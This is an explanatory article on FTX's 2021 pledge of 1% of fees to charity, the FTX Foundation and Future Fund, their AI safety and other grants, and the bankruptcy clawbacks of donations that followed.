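# FTX's 2021 pledge of exchange fees to charity and the FTX Foundation

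## What FTX promised in February 2021 and how the pledge worked

On 8 February 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised to give 1% of its fee revenue to charity and created the FTX Foundation to distribute the money. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, announced both in a company blog post, *The FTX Foundation for charitable giving* (2021). FTX left many of the pledge's terms open. By the time FTX went bankrupt twenty-one months later, the foundation was better known for the Future Fund, a newer and far larger grant programme that paid for AI safety work among other causes.

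### The exchange and its founder

A cryptocurrency exchange is a marketplace for bitcoin and other digital coins that makes money by charging a small percentage on each trade. Most of FTX's revenue came from derivatives, which are contracts that track the price of a coin without requiring the trader to own it. Ordinary buying and selling of coins brought in only about 16% in 2021, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Posted $1 Billion in Revenue Last Year Amid Crypto Rally* (2022). In a hypothetical trade, someone buying $10,000 of bitcoin at a 0.05% fee would pay the exchange $5, and five cents of that would go to charity under the pledge.

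Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 with Gary Wang. In November 2017 he had started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay to profit from bitcoin selling for 10% to 20% more in Japan than in the United States. He owned 90% of Alameda and, through a holding company, about 80% of FTX Trading, the company behind the main exchange. These details come from FTX Trading's *Complaint* (2023), a lawsuit that the bankrupt companies, under new management, brought against Bankman-Fried's parents. Because he owned most of FTX, most of whatever it gave away came, in economic terms, out of his own stake. The public learned only in November 2022 that Alameda had spent billions of dollars that belonged to FTX's customers.

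Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members practise "earning to give", which means seeking highly paid work in order to donate the proceeds. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, describe it as the view that making a lot of money is ethical if the ultimate goal is to give it away. Bankman-Fried was already doing this before FTX existed, when he worked at the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary, mostly to animal causes, according to his entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. On the day of the launch, he tweeted that he had gone into crypto for the same reason, and that with FTX's recent growth it was "time to do something more official". Leetham's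 *The FTX Foundation is launched to fund charitable causes*, an article for a crypto news site, reproduces the tweet.

### The counter, the vote and the causes

FTX showed a running total on the foundation's web page that rose as customers traded. BlockTempo (2021), a Taiwanese outlet, reported that it stood at $1,650 about ninety minutes after the launch. It passed $2,500 within hours, according to The Block's *Crypto exchange FTX to donate 1% of fee revenue to charities* (2021), and had reached $3,600 when CryptoGlobe reported the news. The total counted money FTX had earmarked, or set aside on paper under its own promise, not money that charities had received. The two were easy to confuse from the start. The Block described the money as earmarked, while BlockTempo wrote that the fund had already "received" it.

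FTX planned to let users vote on where the money went, using the same system through which customers already chose which tokenized stocks (digital tokens that track company shares) the exchange would list next. Leetham explains that this was meant to stop people from swinging the result by opening many accounts. FTX would draw up the first ballot itself, from what it called "a few options that we think are great", and then take suggestions for what was missing. None of the launch reports states whether the result would bind the foundation, or how it would divide the money between a winner and a runner-up.

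FTX Trading's lawsuit also gives some reason to doubt how much customers' votes mattered in practice. In it, the company alleges that Bankman-Fried's father, the Stanford law professor Joseph Bankman, "hand-selected recipients of FTX Group charitable contributions". This is one side's claim, and it concerns the whole group's giving without singling out the 1%.

In the post, FTX asked users what problems the money should address, giving global poverty, climate change and existential risk as examples. Effective altruists use "existential risk" for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, usually citing engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The term was unfamiliar enough in the crypto press that BlockTempo's Chinese version has "emerging or existing catastrophic risks", apparently because the translator guessed at the meaning of "existential".

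Which charities appeared on the first ballot is uncertain. Leetham lists "Effective Altruism", GiveWell (which evaluates charities, chiefly in global health), The Humane League (which campaigns for farmed animals) and OpenAI, the AI laboratory. But she presents them as partners of the foundation, not as options in a vote, and none of the other launch reports names any of them. Her article is also unreliable evidence of what FTX announced at launch. It carries an update date of March 2022 and puts the sum earmarked at over $24 million, while every other launch report puts it in the low thousands of dollars. Someone evidently revised the page later, and the list of partners may date from that revision. Her article is the only basis for the claim that FTX's users could vote money to OpenAI in February 2021, and it does not say this directly.

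### What 1% came to

Bankman-Fried told The Block that FTX had taken $85 million in fees in 2020 and expected $400 million in 2021. On those figures, the pledge would have raised $850,000 had it applied in 2020, and about $4 million in its first year. The Block ties the forecast to a December figure of $200 million, but that is more than double FTX's fees for all of 2020, so it must be an annualised rate or a mistake. FTX put its average trading volume at $5 billion a day. At that volume, $4 million a year meant roughly $1 for charity for every $450,000 customers traded.

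The sum was small compared with what the people around FTX were already giving. The Block counted more than $10 million in donations to date from FTX and its team, and reported that about $7 million had gone to Joe Biden's presidential campaign in 2020. FTX's own post gave a higher figure of "tens of millions of dollars" for charitable causes since the start of 2020.

FTX grew much faster than the forecast. Fortune (2022) described leaked accounts showing revenue of $87 million in 2020 and about $1 billion in 2021. The Block's *FTX generated more than a billion dollars in revenue last year* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried said similar numbers were in the "correct ballpark". One per cent of the 2021 revenue is about $10 million, or somewhat less excluding January, before the pledge began. If the counter started from zero, its pace over the first ninety minutes was already equivalent to about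 $9.6 million a year, more than twice what the forecast implied.

### What FTX left open

Accounts differ on what the 1% was a percentage of. CryptoGlobe, working from the post, described the pledge as 1% of "revenue from fees". The Block wrote "net fee revenue" on the same day, and an FTX press release that July referred to "one percent of all net fees". Neither The Block nor the press release defined "net".

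To calculate "net fees," FTX most likely deducted the money it handed back to traders. Exchanges depend on market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell so that other customers can trade, and often pay these firms instead of charging them fees. CoinDesk's *'A Complete Failure of Corporate Controls'* (2022), a review of FTX's audited accounts, found that market makers with ties to FTX's owners generated negative commissions of $22 million in 2021. FTX also gave rebates and larger referral payments to customers who locked up its own token, FTT (ConsenSys, 2021). Subtracting these amounts is ordinary bookkeeping and would make "net fees" close to what most people mean by fee revenue.

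A second, larger possible deduction is the royalty FTX paid a related company for its trading software, about a quarter of net trading revenue. The royalty came to $22.7 million in 2020 and $250.4 million in 2021, and CoinDesk identifies Bankman-Fried as the recipient. If "net" meant after the royalty, the pledge for 2021 would shrink from about $10 million to about $7.5 million, but the numbers he gave The Block suggest it did not. A royalty of $22.7 million at a quarter implies trading revenue of about $90 million in 2020, close to his $85 million, whereas deducting the royalty would have left about $68 million. These figures hint at how he used the words in conversation but don't define them. Either way, the 2021 royalty was at least about twenty-five times the amount pledged to charity.

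It was also unclear who held the money. In its July 2021 release, the FTX Foundation (2021) defined itself as "a collective group consisting of companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried and related contributors", which does not identify a legal owner for the money. Related companies also handled much of FTX's treasury and paid a significant share of its bills, according to CoinDesk, and held $1.2 billion on its behalf at the end of 2021. Money earmarked for charity could therefore have sat in an account run by another of Bankman-Fried's companies, or in no separate account at all, before it was donated. In May 2022 the foundation's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, told Beaty and Gamboa that it was "a bit shoestring", with about five people who were still working out how to structure the charitable projects.

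FTX set no deadline for payment in any of the reported terms. In its July release, the foundation reported that it had earmarked more than $10 million that year but donated just over $3 million. The earmarked total must have included money from outside the fee pledge, because 1% of fees would reach $10 million only on about $1 billion of revenue, which FTX took all of 2021 to earn.

The launch reports also didn't mention any outside check on the counter. Two accounting firms audited FTX's companies for 2020 and 2021, but neither gave an opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure that money goes where the books say it does. Visitors to the website had to trust FTX's figures for the fees behind the running total.

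FTX was fairly candid that the arrangements were provisional. "A lot about the FTX Foundation is still up in the air," the company wrote in the post, and it adopted the voting system only "for the time being". The reported terms did not set how long the 1% would last or prevent FTX from changing it.

### Matching, FTX Philanthropy Inc. and FTX Climate

Users could also donate their own money through FTX's platform, and Beaty and Gamboa reported that FTX matched these donations up to $10,000 a day. They do not make clear whether the limit applied to each user or to all users combined. If it applied to all users combined, matching could cost FTX at most $3.65 million a year, nearly as much as the fee pledge was initially expected to yield. FTX later published a single total that combined fees, users' donations and matching, so the programme's headline figure includes customers' money as well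 as FTX's.

These gifts had a more definite destination than the 1%. Users and employees contributed through a programme called FTX Giving to FTX Philanthropy Inc., a non-profit, according to the foundation's description of itself, reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide (2022). The sources disagree about how FTX Philanthropy relates to the foundation. In court papers, FTX Trading's lawyers treat "FTX Philanthropy" as a new name that the foundation took in late 2022, while the foundation describes FTX Philanthropy Inc. as one organisation within a wider "philanthropic collective".

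The foundation launched its first major programme, FTX Climate, on 27 July 2021. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin use a lot of electricity, and FTX had said in May that it would become carbon neutral within the year. It bought offsets for 100,000 tons of carbon for a little over $1 million, or about $10 a ton. Nearly all came from forest projects in Alaska, Colombia and Nicaragua, and the rest from a maker of cleaner cooking stoves for African countries. The foundation committed a further $1 million to permanent carbon removal and over $500,000 to the research and policy groups Giving Green, CarbonPlan and the Good Food Institute. It also promised the Honnold Foundation $250,000 over three years for solar panels, starting with projects in the Amazon.

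The total was about $2.75 million, a large share of the $4 million FTX had expected the pledge to yield in a year. More than a third of the total went to offsetting the effects of FTX's own business. Many companies would record that as an operating cost, and it is unclear from the release whether FTX counted it towards the 1%.

In Inside Philanthropy's *A Young Crypto-Billionaire’s Nascent Approach to Giving* (2021), Bankman-Fried explained how he and his colleagues had picked the recipients. For offsets, they researched which sellers "seemed most legitimate". For the other grants, they weighed each group's case for its long-term effect. He wanted to give the FTX community "a voice", but did not mention a vote when explaining the choices.

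In the same interview, Bankman-Fried said he expected the foundation to be "primarily" a vehicle for FTX's grantmaking, and called his personal giving "a separate thing". That division did not last. When the Future Fund opened in February 2022, Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* described the foundation as funded primarily by Bankman-Fried. By that October, the foundation named him and other senior FTX figures as its principal funders, with users and employees as secondary contributors.

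## How the foundation came to run the Future Fund and pay for AI safety work

### From fellowships to a professional grantmaker

On 25 October 2021, three months after launching FTX Climate, the foundation invited effective altruists to come and work in the Bahamas, where FTX now had its headquarters. The FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) described the programme's aims as supporting people doing "exciting work" and starting a local effective altruism community. Applicants needed a job or project in effective altruism that they could do from the islands. Fellows would get travel, up to six months' housing, a shared office and a $10,000 stipend. The foundation expected to take 10 to 25 people in the first round, so the stipends would cost at most $250,000, not counting travel and housing. The fee pledge could have covered a programme of that size. The organisers chose fellows from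 application forms and, in some cases, interviews, and FTX's customers had no part in the choice.

A bigger change came in November, when Nick Beckstead joined the foundation as chief executive. Beckstead had a doctorate in philosophy and had pledged to give half his after-tax income to fighting global poverty until he retired. According to his entry on the EA Forum, he came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, where he had overseen much of the research and giving on global catastrophic risks. The foundation was now run by a professional grantmaker who specialised in the kind of danger that FTX had listed in February as only one of three examples.

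The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. In its launch post, the Future Fund (2022) said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion. It especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Blockworks counted 38 suggestions on the fund's list, including pathogen sterilisation, alternative voting systems and a new university. According to the EA Forum, the foundation launched a separate programme, FTX Community, the same month to cover global poverty and animal welfare.

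Beckstead led a team of four. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was an unpaid adviser, as he later wrote in *A personal statement on FTX*. The other two were Ketan Ramakrishnan and Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Aschenbrenner "a driving force behind this". Avital Balwit had joined them by June.

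### Did the pledge lead to the Future Fund?

The pledge provided the foundation's name and the organization under which the fund operated, but little or none of its money. In its launch post, the fund described the foundation as "funded primarily by Sam Bankman-Fried", with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, a senior executive at Alameda; Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. The post did not list exchange fees as a source. The FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt companies under new management, later sued all four people (Fortune, 2023).

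The grants were also too large for the pledge to have been their main source. In a progress update, the Future Fund (2022) reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, all in less than four months. At 1%, FTX would have needed $13.2 billion in fees to cover them, and its revenue for all of 2021 was about $1 billion. Some fee money may have reached the fund through the foundation, but even 1% of the whole year's fees would have covered less than 8% of the total. When the fund launched, Blockworks put the total FTX had set aside for charity at just over $18 million, less than a fifth of the minimum the fund planned to distribute that year.

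It is partly true that customers' fees paid for the grants, since the founders' fortunes came from the same exchange. But that would have been equally true without the 1% pledge. Bankman-Fried had planned to give away his earnings since he was 20, and he would probably have paid for something like the Future Fund anyway.

Outsiders had trouble establishing the foundation's legal status. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, wrote under the launch post that the university had been unable to confirm the foundation's US tax-exempt status, which it needed to do before it could reduce its overhead charges. A Berkeley applicant asked for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas.

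### Who chose the grants

Under the February 2021 plan, FTX's users would have voted on recipients. At the Future Fund, staff and people they had selected chose the recipients in three ways.

The fund's favourite method was regranting, which gave outside individuals, called regrantors, a budget to recommend grants from. In its announcement, the Future Fund (2022) said that large funders "aren't always aware of the best opportunities" and that it hoped people with their own networks would find them. It set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. The programme started with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by June, though over half of them had not yet made a grant. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund also recruited more than 50 people who could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of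 interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours, and paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well.

The open call ran for three weeks from the launch, and anyone could apply. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. Staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the good applications came from people already in the movement or working on the fund's causes. Reviewing took about twice as long as staff had hoped, and they had no plans to hold another open call soon.

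The remaining grants were staff-led, meaning Beckstead's team found the recipients itself. These 25 grants accounted for about $73 million, or 55% of the money, although the fund presented them as a background activity and the other two routes as its real experiment.

| Route | All grants | Total value | AI grants | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
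| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All routes | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The fund rounded its figures, so the columns of money do not add up exactly.

### What the fund paid for in AI

AI received the most grants, 76 of the 262, but ranked third by money, with about $20 million. Effective altruism itself received $34 million, and "biorisk and recovery from catastrophe", which includes engineered pandemics, received $30 million. The average AI grant was about $260,000, roughly half the average across all causes.

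The gap between AI's share of the number of grants and its share of the money comes mostly from the staff-led grants. Regrantors put about 35% of their money into AI, whereas the staff put in about 7%, all through a single grant. The staff did not necessarily care less about AI. Many AI grants supported students or individual researchers, who need far less money than a vaccine company such as HelixNano, in which the staff chose to invest $10 million. These totals exclude FTX's investment in the AI company Anthropic, which was not a foundation grant.

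The largest AI-related regrant in the update was $5 million to Ought, a research organisation building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The grant's safety purpose was to support Ought's work on systems that reach answers through steps people can inspect, so that people could still supervise AI on tasks where they could not easily judge the final answer. If the fund classed this grant under AI, it made up nearly half of what regrantors gave in that area.

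Through the open call, the fund gave $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work with students and collaborators on the theory of alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Staff highlighted it as a project they might not otherwise have considered. A $50,000 regrant paid for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose entrants had to determine whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under some unknown condition. Another regrant, of up to $490,000, supported a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students.

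The fund explained its interest in AI most fully on 23 September 2022, when it announced a competition called the AI Worldview Prize. It considered AI the development most likely to change humanity's course this century. Its main fears were that AI systems might pursue power in ways their makers did not intend, until people lost most of their influence over the future, and that a few people with the most advanced systems might gain enormous power and misuse it.

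In the competition, the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. Beckstead gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do any human job at low cost, would arrive by 2043. If AGI arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose much of its potential through loss of control of AGI. An argument that moved the second figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000. Moving either figure below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Because the estimates were Beckstead's own and the fund would judge the entries itself, it added a panel of independent forecasters who could award further prizes to entrants it had wrongly passed over.

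The fund also planned at least six smaller prizes of $15,000 or $50,000, though it might award fewer of these if anyone won a larger one. FTX failed six weeks before the 23 December deadline, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) later held a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes, partly so that people who had already begun an entry would still publish it.

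### A foundation without an endowment

The Future Fund had no endowment, a stock of assets that a charity owns outright, so it depended on continued donations. Bankman-Fried told The New York Times in October 2022 that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because too little of his wealth was in a form he could easily spend.

After the collapse, critics within effective altruism called this a basic failure of risk management. They said the donors should have given the foundation shares or cryptocurrency early on, and the foundation should have sold them for cash under a board that FTX and Alameda insiders did not control. This criticism applied even if nobody could have foreseen the fraud, because an honest donor can also lose a fortune.

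Some defenders replied that a foundation could not simply sell FTX shares on a stock market, because the company was private. This defence is weak, because investors pointed out that owners of fast-growing private companies routinely sold shares to other investors in 2020 and 2021, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Bankman-Fried had cashed out $300 million while FTX was raising money.

An endowment would have protected grant recipients only if the donors had funded it while they were still solvent, with money that didn't come from fraud. Otherwise, it might mainly have left more for FTX's creditors to recover. Once the staff suspected that an endowment's money came from fraud, they could not properly have given it away, and a court might also have frozen it. Under American law, those running a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made while insolvent, going back two years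 under federal law and up to six under some state laws.

That reply does not address the complaint about who was in charge. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their connections, lists six names under the foundation's leadership and staff, and four of them are the FTX and Alameda executives who financed the foundation. The list does not separate directors from employees, so it is poor evidence of who held legal control, but it is consistent with the critics' view that the donors had not given up control of the money. We can only guess whether outside directors would have noticed anything wrong at FTX.

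The grantmakers also had close ties to some recipients. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, pointed to $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million for Longview, a grantmaker whose website listed both Beckstead and MacAskill as advisers. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), recalled that he and the two men were founding trustees of the Centre. The two grants, both staff-led, made up about 40% of the money that staff gave out directly by June.

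In the June update, the staff described checking regrantors' recommendations for conflicts of interest but did not describe a similar check on their own. They said they expected the best staff-led grants to find funding elsewhere. That suggests other funders saw the recipients as credible, but it also weakens the case for choosing them over less well-connected applicants.

### The team resigns

The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, according to Kahn. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that the foundation had "quickly become a major funder" of organisations in effective altruism and others focused on the long-term future. Many of these organisations were expecting further payments when FTX ran out of money in early November.

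The whole team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill, Balwit and Ramakrishnan wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded them. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders but said they did not yet fully know what had gone wrong.

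They also warned recipients that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but did not say how many or how much money was involved. Although they no longer worked for the fund, they gave an email address for questions and promised to answer as best they could.

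## How much was set aside, paid out and returned

FTX's published totals mix money at different stages, which makes it hard to work out how much grantees lost. For example, Building a Stronger Future, another foundation that Bankman-Fried funded, promised the investigative journalism non-profit ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemic preparedness and biological threats. Beaty and Gamboa reported that ProPublica received a third of this, about $1.7 million, in February 2022 and expected the rest in yearly payments until 2024. When FTX failed, the foundation put the remaining payments on hold.

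Earmarked money has been set aside but not yet paid out, and returned money is what recipients later handed to the FTX estate. The best figures for money paid out and returned come from the estate, which could search FTX's records. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024) presented them to the bankruptcy court, which had appointed Cleary to review the estate's investigations.

| Date | Amount | Stated by | What it counts | Stage |
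|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2021 | About $2,500 | FTX's website | 1% of fees, hours after launch | Earmarked |
| 27 July 2021 | Over $10 million | FTX Foundation | Money for charity in 2021, sources not given | Earmarked |
| 27 July 2021 | Over $3 million | FTX Foundation | Gifts to "a variety of charities" | Disbursed |
| 28 February 2022 | $9.5 million | Blockworks | Fees | Earmarked |
| 28 February 2022 | $8.7 million | Blockworks | Users' own contributions | Earmarked |
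| June 2022 | $132 million | Future Fund | Its grants and investments | Committed |
| 1 September 2022 | $160 million | Future Fund, quoted by Kahn | Its awards | Committed |
| October 2022 | $140 million | FTX Foundation, quoted by The New York Times | All giving, $90 million of it through the Future Fund | Probably disbursed |
| November 2022 | Over $24 million | FTX, quoted by Beaty and Gamboa | Fees, users' gifts and matching | Unclear |
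| November 2022 | $190 million | FTX Foundation and related non-profits, quoted by Beaty and Gamboa | All giving | Unclear |
| May 2024 | Over $200 million | Cleary | Gifts from the whole FTX group to over 300 non-profits | Disbursed |
| May 2024 | About $70 million | Cleary | Repayments by over 50 non-profits without litigation | Returned |

### Did FTX set aside 1%?

FTX probably did set aside the pledged 1% of its fees in the first year. Its 2021 revenue was $1.02 billion, and 1% of that is $10.2 million, close to the $9.5 million it had earmarked from fees by the end of February 2022.

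However, the two figures cover different periods. The pledge began on 8 February 2021, so the earmarked total covers almost 13 months. If revenue had come in evenly at the 2021 rate, FTX would have taken about $1.08 billion in that time, and 1% of that is $10.8 million. $9.5 million would be exactly 1% of fees if fees made up about 88% of revenue, which is plausible for a company that made most of its money from trading.

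The total is further evidence that "net fees" did not mean fees after the software royalty, because 1% of fees after the royalty would have been roughly $8 million.

Users contributed nearly half of the $18.2 million earmarked by February 2022. They were probably also the main source of money other than fees in the July 2021 total.

It is harder to tell whether FTX kept to 1% after that. FTX's total of more than $24 million when it collapsed also includes matching, and it may have been months old, since Leetham's article, as updated in March 2022, already had the same figure. If the total was current in November, FTX had added only about $6 million from all three sources since February. At the 2021 rate, 1% of revenue alone would have come to about $7 million over those months. That would mean FTX was earmarking less than before, perhaps because customers were trading less.

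### Did charities receive the fee money?

In its July 2021 release, the FTX Foundation mentioned gifts for flood relief in Henan, China, and for India's oxygen shortage during the pandemic. It did not name the charities, give the amounts, or say whether the money came from fees, users or the founders.

In February 2022, FTX put donations by the company and its employees at "more than $10 million", according to Blockworks, the same figure The Block had reported a year earlier. The wording allows for growth, but it is weak evidence that another $9.5 million was paid out in between.

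The estate's investigators did not find a separate stream of fee money either. Cleary quotes their finding that the foundation's grants came from "a variety of bank accounts", several of which held customers' money mixed with the company's. Nobody could therefore trace a particular dollar from a trading fee to a charity.

Whether FTX kept its promise depends on how the promise is read. If FTX only had to give charities an amount equal to 1% of its fees, it gave many times that, because the foundation's other giving was far larger. If it had to give them part of the fee revenue itself, there is good evidence that FTX calculated the amount but very little that it made the payments.

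### How much the foundation paid out

The Future Fund's $160 million can exceed the $140 million for the whole foundation if the first figure is money promised and the second is money paid. The Future Fund had already committed $132 million by June, so the $90 million attributed to it in October cannot have been everything it had promised. On this reading, about $70 million of the $160 million, or a little over 40%, was still unpaid. Grantees may eventually have lost more or less than that, since the fund may have made both new awards and further payments in its last weeks.

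The remaining $50 million went through other parts of the foundation. Bankman-Fried had said in an interview that he donated $50 million in 2021, before the Future Fund opened. This may be the same money, or the amounts may match by coincidence.

The $190 million is the least clear of the three totals. It was $50 million higher than the foundation's figure a month earlier. Beaty and Gamboa attribute it to the foundation together with "other related nonprofits", so some of the increase may come from counting more organisations. Some may also come from counting unpaid instalments. For example, the total may include the whole ProPublica grant, about $3.3 million of which never arrived. The Future Fund's June total already included regrants, so adding some $30 million of regrants to the fund's $160 million to reach $190 million would probably count them twice.

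The estate's figure of more than $200 million is better evidence of what charities received, but it covers the whole FTX group, including other companies that gave money. For instance, the estate alleges that Joseph Bankman directed more than $5.5 million to Stanford University, his employer.

### How clawbacks work

A clawback is a legal demand that a recipient return money paid out before a bankruptcy. The two main grounds in American law are that the payer meant to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, or that the payer, whatever its intent, was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. Charities are exposed on the second ground because a donor normally gets nothing of equivalent value for a gift. Having already spent the money on good works is not in itself a defence.

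Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware applied these rules to Goodly Labs, an AI non-profit, in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* of 27 February 2026. Goodly received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. The estate sued on 8 November 2024, just before its two-year deadline. The FTX Recovery Trust, which has taken over the estate's claims, wants the full $685,000 back.

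Goodly argued that the money had come from the foundation, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. Owens held that the trust's allegations were enough to answer this. The trust alleged that the money left the bankrupt companies and passed through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. It also alleged that Bankman-Fried was the foundation's sole member, roughly the equivalent of an owner in a non-profit, and that he, Ellison, Singh and Wang were among its directors. If so, critics were right that the donors had never given up control of the foundation.

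On intent, Owens accepted that donations could have helped to hide the fraud and attract investors by improving the executives' reputations. But she dismissed a separate claim of unjust enrichment, because the trust had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. That omission did not defeat the clawback claim. Owens has not ruled that Goodly must pay, since at this stage a judge has to take the trust's allegations as true.

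Some recipients think the law is too hard on charities. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley organisation that FTX funded, called it "kind of broken". He suggested extending a 1998 law that protects some donations by individuals to cover foundations and companies. Another forum user pointed out that this would not help in a case like FTX's, because the 1998 law gives no protection when the donor intended to defraud creditors. Shortening the period that clawbacks can reach would let owners of failing companies give what was left to their favourite causes. The same user argued that a charity at least gets some use out of a donation, whereas the victims get nothing. That is a good reason to make charities return something, but it does not determine how much of the money they spent in good faith they should return.

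### What recipients returned

The estate's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell compiled a list of more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first. They concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in. With a second law firm, they contacted over 300 non-profits and used court-backed demands for information when recipients didn't cooperate. The $70 million that Cleary reports was about a third of what those non-profits had received.

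More than a third of that $70 million probably came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that included the Centre for Effective Altruism. They agreed to pay $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). The British charity paid $4.3 million of this. Part of the money had come from FTX, and other donors agreed to let their gifts cover the rest. An investigation that ended in September 2023 found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.

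Organisations funded through the American charity were at less risk of being sued. A court filing for the charity's settlement stated that suing many of the smaller ones would be uneconomical and that they might have extra defences, according to a comment on *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum.

Lightcone could not repay everything. Lever's *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the estate sued over roughly $5 million given to Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, the Berkeley non-profit that Lightcone was legally part of. Habryka wrote that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it before the collapse, mainly on offices and on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The remaining $1 million was a deposit that FTX had paid for a property purchase. He said the deposit was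 still with the company handling the sale and had never belonged to Lightcone.

Habryka said Lightcone had offered a settlement worth a large part of its assets, apparently between $700,000 and $900,000, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer. On the advice of several lawyers, he had also ignored some of the estate's earlier messages, and he later considered this a mistake. In July 2024 the non-profit asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed", according to Lever's *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (2024).

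The estate's largest suit over the foundation's activities, filed in July 2023, concerned $71.6 million. The estate counted only about $3.25 million of that as a gift. The rest was mostly investments in life-sciences companies, made through Latona Biosciences Group, which the estate called a "sham" non-profit. The defendants included Bankman-Fried, Beckstead, several companies and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a foundation employee who worked on the investments.

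The estate alleged that Rheingans-Yoo asked a colleague to wire $50 million to one company before Latona had a bank account, although the formal agreement was for only $35 million. He denied wrongdoing and said he had analysed each investment carefully. The estate did not allege that he or Beckstead knew about the fraud at FTX. According to Cleary, the estate had settled with everyone except Bankman-Fried by May 2024.

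A few people tried to return money unasked. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a grantee named Elizabeth writes that she had received $33,000 and still had about a fifth of it when FTX collapsed. After the deadline for clawbacks passed in November 2024, she emailed the estate for months and got no reply. She planned to donate the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, because FTX's donors had shown little interest in American poverty and she did not want the theft to advance causes the thieves supported.

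Elizabeth thought grantees could keep what they had already earned or spent, including taxes and the cost of moving home. A commenter agreed about individuals, who had given up other paid work, but not about charities. The commenter argued that if a cancer charity spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research, repaying the same amount later leaves it roughly where it would have been without the gift. That is too optimistic about charities like Lightcone, which would have to cut other work or raise the money from new donors.

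### The customer's gift and the employee's bonus

Customers who had donated through FTX could not necessarily get their money back. On 12 August 2025 a Delaware bankruptcy judge rejected a former customer's claim for nearly $700,000 that had gone to FTX's charity. The judge said the customer had not proved his account of what later happened to the money, according to Geoghegan's *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11* (2025). The trust's argument against Goodly, that the foundation and the bankrupt companies were in effect one, would seem to help such a customer, but the court in that case has so far considered only whether the trust's allegations would be enough to support its claims if true.

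Rheingans-Yoo had more success claiming a donation that FTX had promised but never made. The fullest account is jk's *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*, an article for the crypto outlet Odaily, though it dates the decisive hearing a year too early and wrongly describes the life-sciences suit as still wholly unresolved. According to the article, a shared document titled "Final Ross Terms" included a bonus for him of at least $1 million, half in cash and half as a gift to a charity he chose. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried set each half at $650,000. FTX failed before Rheingans-Yoo had named a charity, but the court later allowed his claim for the charitable half.

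He first chose Manifold for Charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). The trust objected that he sat on the charity's board and that the estate was already trying to recover money from Manifold. He then proposed 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster. According to jk, the trust's lawyers replied that the court's order allowed a gift to "the" effective altruism charity, so he could not pick a second one.

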